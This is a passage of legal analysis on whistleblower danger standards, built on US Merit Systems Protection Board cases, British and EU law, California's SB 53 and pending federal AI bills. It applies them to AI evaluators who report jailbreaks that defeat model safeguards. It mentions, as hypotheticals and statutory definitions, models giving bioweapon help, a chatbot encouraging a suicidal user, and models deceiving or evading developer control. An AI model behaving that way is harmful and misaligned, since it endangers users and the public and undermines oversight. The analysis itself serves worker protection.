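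Courts do have a good reason to be more comfortable with the road. Police can count road deaths, but there are no 1,000-year records for the plant, so the engineer's figure comes from a calculation that may be wrong. If her probability could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 100 expected deaths a year. A rule based only on multiplying probability by deaths would also be easy to abuse. An employee could assert a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths and report 1,000 expected deaths a year, without evidence for the probability or the death toll.

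Under the reasonable-belief test, the engineer does not have to prove that the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, only that a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach a similar estimate. The test can therefore help her if she has miscalculated, but not if the tribunal accepts her estimate and decides that a 1 in 1,000 chance is too small.

### Whether great severity can make up for low likelihood

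None of these rulings sets a numerical threshold for how likely harm must be. They also don't directly decide whether a tribunal should accept a lower probability when the possible disaster is larger, and there are serious arguments on both sides of that question.

An employer would first argue that severity counts only towards whether a danger is substantial, so it cannot make up for a low likelihood, which makes the danger less specific. Stark reasoned this way in *Etzel*, holding that the undisputed seriousness of lead poisoning did not make Etzel's statements more specific. He cited *Standley*, in which even the prospect of an undetected nuclear explosion had not been enough.

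An employee would begin with the Senate committee's 1978 example of a reactor engineer. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system may be unlikely to melt down in any particular year. The committee wanted to protect the engineer anyway, presumably because a meltdown would be so bad. Since the court derived its factors from that example, it would be odd if they excluded him. The court also warned against relying on harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions", but it never required harm to be more likely than not. The valve could fail during a normal day's work, so the engineer at the chemical plant can argue that a disaster could happen under ordinary conditions, even though it rarely would.

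*Aquino* is the best decided case for an employee. An attack through one security gap at one airport was very unlikely but potentially catastrophic, and the Board protected the warning. The Board began with the consequences of an attack and treated the precautions against attacks as evidence that the danger was both serious and imminent.

The employee's argument seems stronger when she can explain how the disaster would happen. Etzel lost because she had not said what the agency's inaction would change, not because lead poisoning was improbable. Standley did not contest the findings against him, and Herman could not show that anyone was likely to need the room. None of the three had identified a defect, traced how it could kill people and given a credible but low estimate of the probability. Aquino, who won, came closest to doing so, although he gave no estimate.

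No one knows how low the estimate could be and still qualify. The engineer would have a fair argument at 1 in 1,000 a year if she had test data on the valve. At 1 in 1 million, she would probably lose no matter how many people lived near the plant.

### "Likely" in Britain and "imminent" in the European Union

In British law, more depends on the word "likely". The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information that they reasonably believe tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The Act does not require the danger to be substantial or specific, but the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

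In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a human-resources consultant had warned that a client's redundancy plans could break employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" meant more than a possibility or a risk, and that the information had to tend to show that a breach was probable or more probable than not. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal overruled part of *Kraus*, holding that a worker may be reasonably mistaken about whether a legal duty exists, but it left the definition of "likely" unchanged.

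On its face, this test is much stricter than the American one, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 is far below "more probable than not". But *Kraus* concerned breaches of the law, and the Act's safety provision uses the word "endangered". A worker arguably has to show only that people will probably be in danger, not that they will probably be hurt. People who live beside a plant with a dangerous valve may already be in danger.

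Later British rulings also give workers some help. In *Soh v Imperial College* (2015), the appeal tribunal said that a worker need not believe an allegation is true, as long as she reasonably believes that her information tends to show it. In a disability discrimination case, *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), the House of Lords read "likely" to mean "could well happen". A whistleblower could ask for the same reading, although a tribunal might answer that the word serves a different purpose in whistleblowing law.

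The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 uses urgency more narrowly, as one ground for going public without reporting first. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, so it generally does not cover a hazard that breaches none of those rules. A breach that has not happened yet must be "very likely to occur". Someone who reports to the authorities and gets no appropriate response in time may go public. A person may also go public without reporting first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The same is true in some other cases, such as when the authorities may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

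Because the directive refers to an "imminent or manifest" danger, an obvious danger could qualify even if it were years away. The example of irreversible damage also leaves more room to consider severity when the timing is uncertain. An EU worker who reports a breach to a regulator does not have to show either kind of danger. Under the American danger standard, an employee may have to address timing even if she never goes public. Standley told only his supervisor about the sensor but still lost, partly because he could not say when the harm might occur.

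## How specific and how serious the danger must be

A warning of likely and imminent harm can still fail if it does not identify the danger. An employee named Sazinski complained that a planned reorganisation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development would affect health and safety, but he did not identify any hazard. In 1997 the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against him, holding that the law does not protect someone who reveals a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing. In a separate opinion in *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2009), the Board's chairman, Neil McPhie, recalled its conclusion that Sazinski's safety claims did "not even rise to the level of vagueness".

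The Federal Circuit adopted this rule in 2008, and Judge Dyk repeated it in *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). The rule describes warnings that fail, but a warning that names a specific thing can also fail. The employee who reported an alarm that reset itself lost in the Ninth Circuit because he never said what harm it could do.

The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. An administrative judge mistakenly wrote "substantial or specific danger" in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Initial Decision* (2022). With "or", the law would protect even a completely vague warning if the feared disaster was bad enough.

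### What made the successful warnings specific

In his 2009 opinion, McPhie sorted earlier rulings by outcome and compared the facts employees gave. The Federal Circuit adopted much of his summary the next year. The table shows three warnings he listed as successful (*Braga*, *Wojcicki* and *Woodworth*) and two that the Board accepted later.

| Case | What the employee reported | Who could get hurt | Harm by then |
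|---|---|---|---|
| *Braga* (1992) | Body armour designed for weaker threats than real mines posed | Soldiers relying on it | None mentioned |
| *Wojcicki* (1996) | A defective sandblasting hood that let in toxic dust | The operator and other workers | He was coughing up blood |
| *Woodworth* (2007) | Caustic and cancer-causing residue on missiles that workers took apart | Those workers | Irritated skin, eyes and nose, and many sinus infections |
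| *Wadhwa* (2009) | Examination rooms with no panic button or second exit | Medical staff | Patients had threatened staff at least twice |
| *Aquino* (2014) | Missing posts that had guided passengers through airport screening | Air travellers | None |

Each employee named a physical object or arrangement and described how it could injure someone. Wojcicki and Woodworth could also cite their own symptoms, so the Board did not have to estimate how likely a future injury was.

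In 2006, Dom Wadhwa, a doctor at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia, wrote to the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general after a patient walked into his examination room uninvited and threatened him. He reported that the furniture was arranged so that a patient could pin a doctor against the wall, that doctors received no information about patients' criminal backgrounds, and that the charts of potentially violent patients carried no warning. In *Dom Wadhwa v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2009), the Merit Systems Protection Board found a reasonable causal link between these conditions and the threats.

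The administrative judge had thought Wadhwa revealed nothing new, because anyone who walked into the hospital could see its guards and cameras. The Board replied that visitors could not see many of the gaps and would not necessarily recognise the danger in those they could see. Wadhwa knew from experience what the layout meant for a doctor facing a violent patient. An AI specialist might similarly reveal a danger in a model's published answers by explaining why text that looks harmless to most readers would help someone grow a pathogen.

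Aquino got his job back, but some of the other cases are weaker precedents than they look. Woodworth's allegations were only enough to get his case heard. He evidently lost in the end, because he appealed to the Federal Circuit, which affirmed the Board's ruling without an opinion in 2009 (*Kenneth L. Woodworth v. Department of the Navy*). Wojcicki could rely on a workplace-safety regulation as well as the danger standard. Wadhwa's letter qualified, but the hospital proved that it would have moved him anyway, partly because of patient complaints and his request not to return to his old director.

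### Similar complaints that failed

McPhie also described two security guards who lost their cases. One, Smart, complained in general terms that his training was inadequate, and the other, Mogyorossy, that he could load only three shells into a gun that held four. The Board dismissed each complaint as speculation that "there could possibly be danger at some point in the future".

Like the two guards, Aquino and Wadhwa worried about being less able to deal with trouble. But Aquino could rely on a long history of attacks on aircraft, and Wadhwa on two recent incidents at his own hospital. Neither guard gave the Board a reason to expect an attack at his post. A whistleblower who fears an attack therefore needs some evidence that attackers exist, as well as evidence of the weakness they would exploit.

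Smart's complaint also resembles Julie Johnston's warning about unqualified safety reviewers at a nuclear-weapons agency. But Johnston described earlier accidents and exercises with live ammunition, while Smart identified no injury and no particular way one might happen.

A disclosure about a grave subject still needs specific details. In 1981 the Board ruled against Prescott, who had objected when a federal child-health institute dropped child abuse and neglect from its mission. Prescott offered no evidence of how the change would affect any child.

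Charles Abrahamsen gave much more detail and still lost. He was a hip and knee surgeon at a veterans' hospital in Florida, and he believed his colleagues gave too many patients a general anaesthetic when a spinal anaesthetic would be safer. At a meeting about a patient who had died of a stroke after a hip replacement, he presented evidence that general anaesthesia made strokes five times as common in such operations. After a hearing, an administrative judge found that none of his six disclosures qualified. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the decision in *Charles E. Abrahamsen v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021).

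The medical literature generally supported Abrahamsen, but nobody disputed that the overall risk of serious complications was "very, very low". The court concluded that even a patient about to have surgery under general anaesthetic faced little likelihood of impending harm. It also mattered that general anaesthesia met the accepted standard of care, and that no evidence linked it to what happened to the patients discussed at the meetings. Abrahamsen also wrongly said that every hip and knee replacement at the hospital was done under general anaesthetic. Testimony showed that other surgeons used spinal anaesthesia, and the court thought he could have found this out.

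The court's point about low risk depends on whether the risk is measured for one patient or for all of them. Suppose that 1 patient in 10,000 has a stroke with a spinal anaesthetic and 5 in 10,000 with a general one. A patient given the general anaesthetic still has only a 0.05% chance of a stroke. But if a hospital system does 5,000 such operations a year, using general anaesthetic for all of them adds two strokes a year on average. In *Aquino*, the Board considered the risk across everyone affected.

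An AI evaluator who reports that a model makes an attack five times as likely could face the same objection. She should give the starting risk and the number of people who will use the model, if she has any basis for estimating them. Her employer might also use the standard-of-care argument and say every other developer releases models with similar weaknesses. That argument is less convincing in a young industry than in surgery, where doctors have decades of results to compare.

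*Abrahamsen* is unpublished and has limited weight as precedent. The court also reviewed the decision deferentially, asking whether it was reasonable and supported by evidence.

### Which details are required

An employee has to identify the source of the danger. She also has to explain how it could injure someone, unless that is obvious. The Board needed little explanation of why staff should change a patient's dressings, but it needed to be told why three shells were more dangerous than four.

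A whistleblower does not have to name a victim. Aquino could not have said which passengers might die, but it was enough that they would be people flying from San Juan. None of the employees described here lost only because they failed to identify a group at risk. Identifying one seems to be helpful but not required, and the group is often clear from the explanation of the danger anyway, as with soldiers who wear defective body armour.

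An injury that has already happened helps a whistleblower's case a great deal, but Aquino won without one. In 2009, McPhie set a high bar for warnings about future injuries, describing the harm in *Braga* and *Johnston* as "almost inevitable". The Board protected Aquino's warning in 2014, even though nobody could have called an attack through one checkpoint in San Juan almost inevitable.

Past misconduct is weaker evidence of a substantial and specific danger if the danger has ended. A respiratory therapist in Detroit told the Secretary of Veterans Affairs in 2017 that a former colleague had lacked the proper credentials. In a nonprecedential order, the Merit Systems Protection Board found his disclosure protected, but not as a report of a substantial and specific danger, because the colleague had already left. An evaluator who reports a flaw that the company has fixed would have a similar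 problem, unless she can show that the fix does not work or that another model has the same flaw.

A whistleblower doesn't need her managers to agree with her. In *Carlos Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), the Transportation Security Administration argued that senior officials had seen no danger in moving the posts. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that this disagreement did not make Aquino's belief unreasonable.

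In *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014), New York's highest court similarly held that an employee's complaint had to identify the employer's activities, policies or practices, so that the employer knew what the case was about, but did not have to name the law the employer had allegedly broken. The case arose under section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which lets employees sue private employers for retaliation and uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until 2022, an employee could rely on that phrase only if the employer had also broken a law or regulation.

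The evaluator with the bioweapon results can name the model and the jailbreak, but it is harder for her to show how the model's answer could lead to a weapon and how that weapon could lead to an injury.

### How bad the injury must be, and who counts as the public

The threatened injury can be fairly modest. In Wadhwa's case, the administrative judge had not decided whether the danger was substantial, so the Board did, finding in one sentence that the prospect of "bodily injury to hospital staff" was serious enough. Chambers's warning about traffic accidents on a parkway qualified without any finding that someone had died. An evaluator who has good evidence of a small number of injuries may therefore do better to report those than to predict thousands of deaths.

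The harm must be to health or safety. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing did not qualify. By the same reasoning, a report that a model helps criminals empty bank accounts might not count as a report of danger, however much money people lost. The employee would need to show that the same ability could hurt people physically, perhaps by disabling a hospital's computers.

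Under the federal rulings, a danger can count as "public" even if it threatens only a few people or only the employer's own staff. Wadhwa was worried about doctors and nurses, Woodworth about workers who dismantled missiles, and an employee in another case about a patient whose dressings went unchanged. But the Board did not explain in *Wadhwa* what "public" means, so the case shows how the Board applied the word without giving reasoning that other courts would have to follow.

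New York courts have disagreed more openly. *Easterson v. Long Island Jewish Medical Center* (1989) required a threat to the public at large, but in *Villarin v. Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012), another state appeals court let a nurse sue the private school that fired her after she reported suspected abuse of one pupil.

An employee can often avoid the problem by describing the practice behind a single incident. One patient's dirty dressings may endanger only that patient, but a ward's failure to change dressings endangers everyone who stays there. Similarly, an employee at an AI company might find a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user to kill himself. If she reports only that conversation, her employer can say it concerned one person. If she runs further tests and finds that the chatbot often responds the same way, she can describe a danger to every suicidal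 person who uses it.

### Body armour as a comparison for AI safeguards

Of these cases, *Braga* is the closest to a report about weak AI safeguards, because it concerned a protective measure that would fail against the real threat. Ceasar Braga designed clothing at an Army research centre in Natick, Massachusetts. His project included overboots, chaps and eye protection for soldiers who cleared anti-personnel mines. He warned that real mines posed a much greater threat than the one he had been told to design for, and that soldiers who relied on the armour could be killed or maimed. He took his concerns to the Office of Special Counsel and to senior officers, including General Colin Powell.

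Judges and Board members have since cited Braga's warning as a model of specificity. He could say what the armour was built to withstand, what it would face, and what would happen to the person wearing it.

An evaluator could describe AI safeguards in the same way. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse direct questions about weapons and tests it only with such questions. The evaluator finds that people who want forbidden help use jailbreaks the company never tried, and that these jailbreaks defeat the safeguards. A successful jailbreak alone shows only that the safeguards have a gap. To match Braga's warning, she would need to show what the company designed the safeguards to stop, how real attackers behave, and what harm the model could help them cause.

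The comparison is imperfect because a mine injures whoever sets it off, while a dangerous answer from an AI model injures nobody until someone acts on it. In this respect the evaluator's case is closer to *Aquino*, where the danger also depended on an attacker.

Software is also easier to repair than armour. A company may be able to block a jailbreak within days and ban the accounts that used it, while the Army would have had to redesign the armour and replace every set. An employer could therefore argue that it would fix the flaw before anyone did serious harm. This argument does not work if the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) are already public, because the company cannot recall the copies.

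The evaluator's argument is stronger than Braga's in one respect, because releasing an AI model with weak safeguards gives attackers a new source of help, and the company can avoid this by delaying the release. The mines would have been in the ground whether or not the Army issued Braga's armour.

Braga lost his case. Judge Skelton (1993), in *Ceasar Braga v. Department of the Army*, recounted that the Board had sent the case back for findings on whether Braga reasonably believed what he said, and the administrative judge then found that he did not. Later summaries tend to obscure this outcome. McPhie and Dyk both wrote that the Board had held his complaint protected. Most likely, the Board had approved the kind of warning he gave before anyone decided whether he had good grounds for it.

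The armour may well have been too weak for the worst mines, but he failed because he had no reasonable basis for believing that soldiers would wear it against them. He had claimed that soldiers would wear it in intense combat, but officials had told him several times, and made clear at meetings, that soldiers would use it only against low-level dangers. The judge also found that the Army would have dismissed him anyway, because he had completed only two of 22 assigned tasks, both late.

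An AI company could use the same defence. If it has told the evaluator that only a few vetted laboratories will get the model, she may not be able to claim a reasonable belief that the public could jailbreak it. Her test results would still be accurate, but they would describe a use that the company had ruled out. She could answer this defence much better if she had a launch plan showing that the company intended to offer the model to the public with the safeguards she had broken.

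## Which version of the standard applies to AI company staff

The standard that applies to AI company staff depends partly on where they work. An evaluator in New York who finds a jailbreak would need a reasonable belief that the company's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger. A colleague in San Francisco who finds the same jailbreak would also have to connect that danger to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If the company sells to the federal government, both may have another claim.

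| Law or bill | Belief required | Extra conditions on a danger report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Reasonable | Usually warn the employer before going to a public body | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Good faith | No added threshold of harm | In force |
| Federal contractor statutes | Reasonable | The employer has a federal contract or grant | In force |
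| California's SB 53 | Reasonable cause | The danger results from a catastrophic risk, and she is a covered employee | In force |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Reasonable cause | Nearly the same as California's | In force from January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reasonable | The danger has met with an inadequate response | Bill |
| Great American AI Act | Not applicable | Covers violations of federal law, not dangers | Discussion draft |

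### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law sets no minimum number of victims. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it covers significant harm to even one person, though New York's appeals courts have disagreed about that. The section also covers many independent contractors, and frontier companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

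A New York employee must normally make a good-faith effort to warn a supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence, among other exceptions. An evaluator who objected internally before the release has already met the warning requirement.

Illinois has an easier test of belief. Its Whistleblower Act protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Until 2025 the Act covered only reports of lawbreaking and required reasonable cause. The change suggests that legislators wanted to protect honest mistakes, including some that a disinterested observer would not make. Suppose an evaluator overlooks a published study showing that a search engine gives novices as much help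 as the model does. A New York judge might find her belief unreasonable because she could easily have read the study. An Illinois judge could still protect her if she honestly missed it, but might doubt her honesty if her belief had no support at all.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends a similar good-faith test for AI whistleblower laws. But the New York and Illinois statutes are of little use to the many evaluators who work in California.

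### Companies with federal contracts

Two federal statutes apply the danger standard to private companies that receive federal contracts or grants. Section 4712 of title 41 covers employees of civilian agencies' contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and section 4701 of title 10 covers their counterparts at the Defense Department and NASA. Both statutes require a reasonable belief and use the WPA's burdens of proof, so a judge would have good reason to follow *Chambers* and the later federal rulings.

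Suppose an AI company sells a document-search tool to the Department of Agriculture, and its evaluator finds the bioweapon jailbreak in a consumer model that no agency uses. She reports it to a congressional committee, which both statutes allow. Does she have a claim even though the danger is unrelated to the contract?

The wording of both statutes favours an employee who reports a danger unrelated to her company's federal contract. Under section 4712, mismanagement and abuse of authority must concern a federal contract or grant, waste must concern federal funds, and a legal violation must relate to a contract or grant. Congress put no such condition on danger. The defence statute separates danger from the other categories even more clearly by giving it its own subparagraph. Both statutes also protect "an employee" of a contractor, whether or not she works on the contract.

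The company's best argument is procedural. Under section 4712, an employee who suffers retaliation complains to the inspector general of the agency "involved", and it is hard to say which agency is involved in a danger unrelated to any contract. The company could also argue that, on the evaluator's reading, one small federal sale would bring every danger in a company's business under a law about government contracting.

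The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), about a law protecting people who report fraud at public companies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the Court extended that law to employees of a public company's private contractors. But the Court left the outer limits of that protection undecided, so the decision does not settle the evaluator's case.

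Her claim is much stronger if an agency uses the model she tested, and AI companies often sell the same underlying model to agencies and the public. The type of agreement her employer has with the government also matters. The Defense Department often pays for prototypes through "other transactions", which fall outside most procurement rules, and a company might argue that such an agreement does not make it a contractor. Both statutes also exclude much intelligence work.

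### California's danger clause, step by step

SB 53 added sections 1107 and 1107.1 to California's Labor Code, effective January 2026. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Others may qualify without having disclosed how much computing power they used.

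To be protected under section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw, the evaluator must be a covered employee and must report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. A warning to California's public health department would not qualify under this section.

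She then needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals the danger, which is close to the federal reasonable-belief test. It should not matter if her managers have already seen her results. In *Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation under section 1102.5 to someone who already knows about it, and section 1107.1 uses the same verb.

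Her information must show that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. California reversed the two adjectives, apparently without changing their meaning, and did not define the phrase. California judges do not have to follow the Federal Circuit, but they will probably look at its decisions because it has interpreted a nearly identical phrase.

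Finally, the danger must be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

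- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition also has exclusions, such as one for information that is publicly accessible elsewhere.

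An employee's report therefore has to pass two tests, one for danger and one for catastrophic risk. If a model could carry out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment but hurts nobody, that is a catastrophic risk, but the employee has no danger to health or safety to report. If the same attack would also shut down a hospital and put ten patients in serious danger, she has a good argument that her report passes both tests. The property damage meets the threshold for catastrophic risk, and nothing in section 1107.1 requires the danger to patients to reach 50 people as well.

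### Whether "foreseeable and material" lowers the bar on likelihood

Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1% chance each year that someone will use the model in a biological attack. She thinks an attack would have a 70% chance of killing or seriously injuring 50 people or fewer and a 30% chance of harming more. The chance of an attack that harms more than 50 people is then 0.3% a year, or about 1 in 330. She can still claim a catastrophic risk, even though the most likely attack would be too small, because the definition covers the risk of a large incident. She cannot count the smaller attacks towards that risk.

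A 1 in 330 chance is foreseeable if the evaluator can explain how the attack would happen. Whether it is "material" is less clear, because the Labor Code does not define the word. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. If a California judge borrowed that approach, a small chance of mass death could easily be material. That would help her, because the Chambers factors do not expressly allow this balancing.

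But she still has to show a specific and substantial danger. If a judge reads that phrase as federal judges have, her employer can argue that a 1 in 330 chance is too low. The catastrophic-risk test would then have made her case harder without relaxing any other requirement.

Under this strict reading, the words "foreseeable and material" would add almost nothing, because a danger of mass death that was likely and imminent would nearly always be foreseeable and material as well. The clause would also protect very few people, because catastrophes are rare. The opposite reading, in which any catastrophic risk automatically counts as a specific and substantial danger, makes the danger test redundant.

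The best reading probably lies between these two. The definition of catastrophic risk would set how likely and how severe the harm must be, and the words "specific and substantial danger" would require the employee to identify the hazard and explain how it threatens people. An employee who identified a model, a jailbreak and a plausible route to a biological attack could then qualify even if the probability of an attack was fairly low. Reporting only that advanced AI might kill everyone would not be enough.

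The bill's history gives employers some support. Under an earlier version, as the Institute for Law & AI described it, an employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that she was disclosing information about a "critical risk", the previous name for much the same idea. Legislators later lowered the required number of victims from 100 to 50, but they also added the danger test. A judge could infer that they wanted a further requirement, but the history doesn't show whether they meant it to be about likelihood or about detail.

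### Who is a covered employee

Section 1107 limits the danger clause to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes harm. Some deception by a model also counts, but not in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

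The evaluator who tests for bioweapon abilities should qualify, because assessing that risk is her job. Who else qualifies is less clear. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since protecting model weights from theft means addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks.

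Whether an employee is covered should depend on their actual work, not their job title. A software engineer whose duties include reviewing a model's safety tests before release has a reasonable claim to be covered, but an accountant who happens to see the results does not. An employer could exploit the uncertainty by writing job descriptions that make very few people responsible for these risks, but employees could use emails and meeting records to show what they did in practice.

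The clause does not cover contractors or outside evaluators. The earlier version of the bill covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope the Institute for Law & AI called close to ideal. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An employee outside the covered group can still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53 or another law.

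### A looser standard for the internal channel

A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. To use this channel, an employee only has to believe "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger of the same kind. The company must update her each month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any she has accused.

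LawAI points out that an employee who honestly believes a test result shows a catastrophic risk can use the channel even if she has misunderstood the test and has no reasonable cause for that belief. But if her managers work out who she is and fire her, she has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a), which requires reasonable cause. The section does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a few people could have seen the result.

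She could plausibly argue that a process that gets people fired for using it honestly is not the "reasonable internal process" the law requires, but that argument is untested. Before using the channel, she should record the facts that make her belief reasonable, as she would before writing to the Attorney General.

### Arguments about the 50-person threshold

LawAI's main objection is that employees can't easily tell whether a risk is catastrophic. AI risks are new and uncertain, and an employee who has to estimate a death toll before speaking up may stay silent. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, similarly criticized the earlier bill in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*. It noted that a problem that ends in catastrophe may at first just "look odd" to a researcher. It also asked what would happen to an employee who had reasonable cause to believe only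 that damage could reach $500 million.

Under the enacted text, an employee who reasonably feared more than $1 billion in damage keeps her protection even if the true figure turns out to be half that. If she had reason to expect at most $500 million, she isn't protected unless she can show a risk to more than 50 people. An honest employee who reports her estimates precisely could therefore hurt her own case, so she would do better to give the range of possible outcomes and not just the most likely one.

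Several arguments favor a high threshold. AIWI acknowledges that it is difficult to protect trade secrets and avoid hundreds of reports about small risks. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. Public disclosure of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. A narrow bill is also easier to pass, and some prominent opponents of California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill were willing to support SB 53.

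The trade-secret argument for this threshold is weak, because section 1107.1 already limits who can receive a report, and writing to the Attorney General does not give secrets to a competitor. The Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting secrets with a secure government office or hotline, which would not require excluding smaller dangers. The worry about too many reports is more serious, since the state needs experts to read them. But AIWI estimates that only hundreds or low thousands of people could report such risks, and not retaliating against them places little burden on an employer.

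Illinois has nevertheless followed California. In May 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) copied California's danger clause almost word for word and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted law protects covered employees who report a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

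An Illinois evaluator would usually do better under the older Whistleblower Act, which requires only good faith and has no 50-person threshold. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill containing the AI law also amended the Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of AI law violations. This suggests that legislators expected AI staff to keep using both laws, although an employer might argue that the AI law replaces the general one for frontier developers.

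### No ruling on SB 53's danger clause yet

As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have applied California's danger clause. The law is less than a year old, and a dispute may never become public if the employee reports internally or settles. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual summaries of covered employees' reports, which may show whether anyone is using the clause.

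The first ruling could come early in a lawsuit, because section 1107.1 lets an employee ask for a temporary order while her case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. At that stage, the judge might interpret the danger clause without deciding the case.

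### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill covers employees and independent contractors in any industry, not just at frontier developers. It protects reports of an "AI violation", which includes a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. A separate category covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

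The words "may pose" could make it easier for an employee to show that harm is likely enough, and she would not need to say how many people would be harmed. Her complaint would go first to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could usually take the case to federal court and have a jury, which might then decide whether a jailbreak shows a substantial and specific danger.

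LawAI welcomed the bill because it would protect people who cannot point to a broken law. Gitau and colleagues also support it, but want Congress to delete "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase makes a whistleblower show both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, and that no comparable statute does this. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could claim that almost any action it took was appropriate.

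The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She would have to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate, but she wouldn't have to prove it. The evaluator whose company releases the model despite her warning would probably meet that test.

The phrase causes more trouble for a first warning. On the day she tells her manager about the jailbreak, the company has not had time to respond, so it has not failed to respond appropriately. If the manager fires her that afternoon, the company could argue that she had reported only a danger, not a failure to respond to one. She might answer that the company should already have had better safeguards, or that firing her was an inappropriate response, but the firing came after the report the bill is supposed to protect, so she could not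 have reported it then. Deleting the phrase would remove the problem.

The bill would also exclude outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work. Gitau and colleagues note that independent organisations often test models under unpaid partnerships with developers. A researcher at one of these organisations would have no claim against the developer if it cut off her access after she reported a danger.

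The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. For the amendment to become law, the Senate would have to adopt it and negotiators would have to keep it in the version both chambers pass.

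### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its whistleblower section does not include the "substantial and specific danger" standard. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the bill's term "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal statutes and rules about developing, deploying or operating AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office likewise mentions only reports of violations.

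The omission is surprising because DLA Piper lists the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte sponsors, among the bills included in the draft. The original bill would protect an evaluator who reported a lawful but dangerous release if she could show an inadequate response, but the draft would not.

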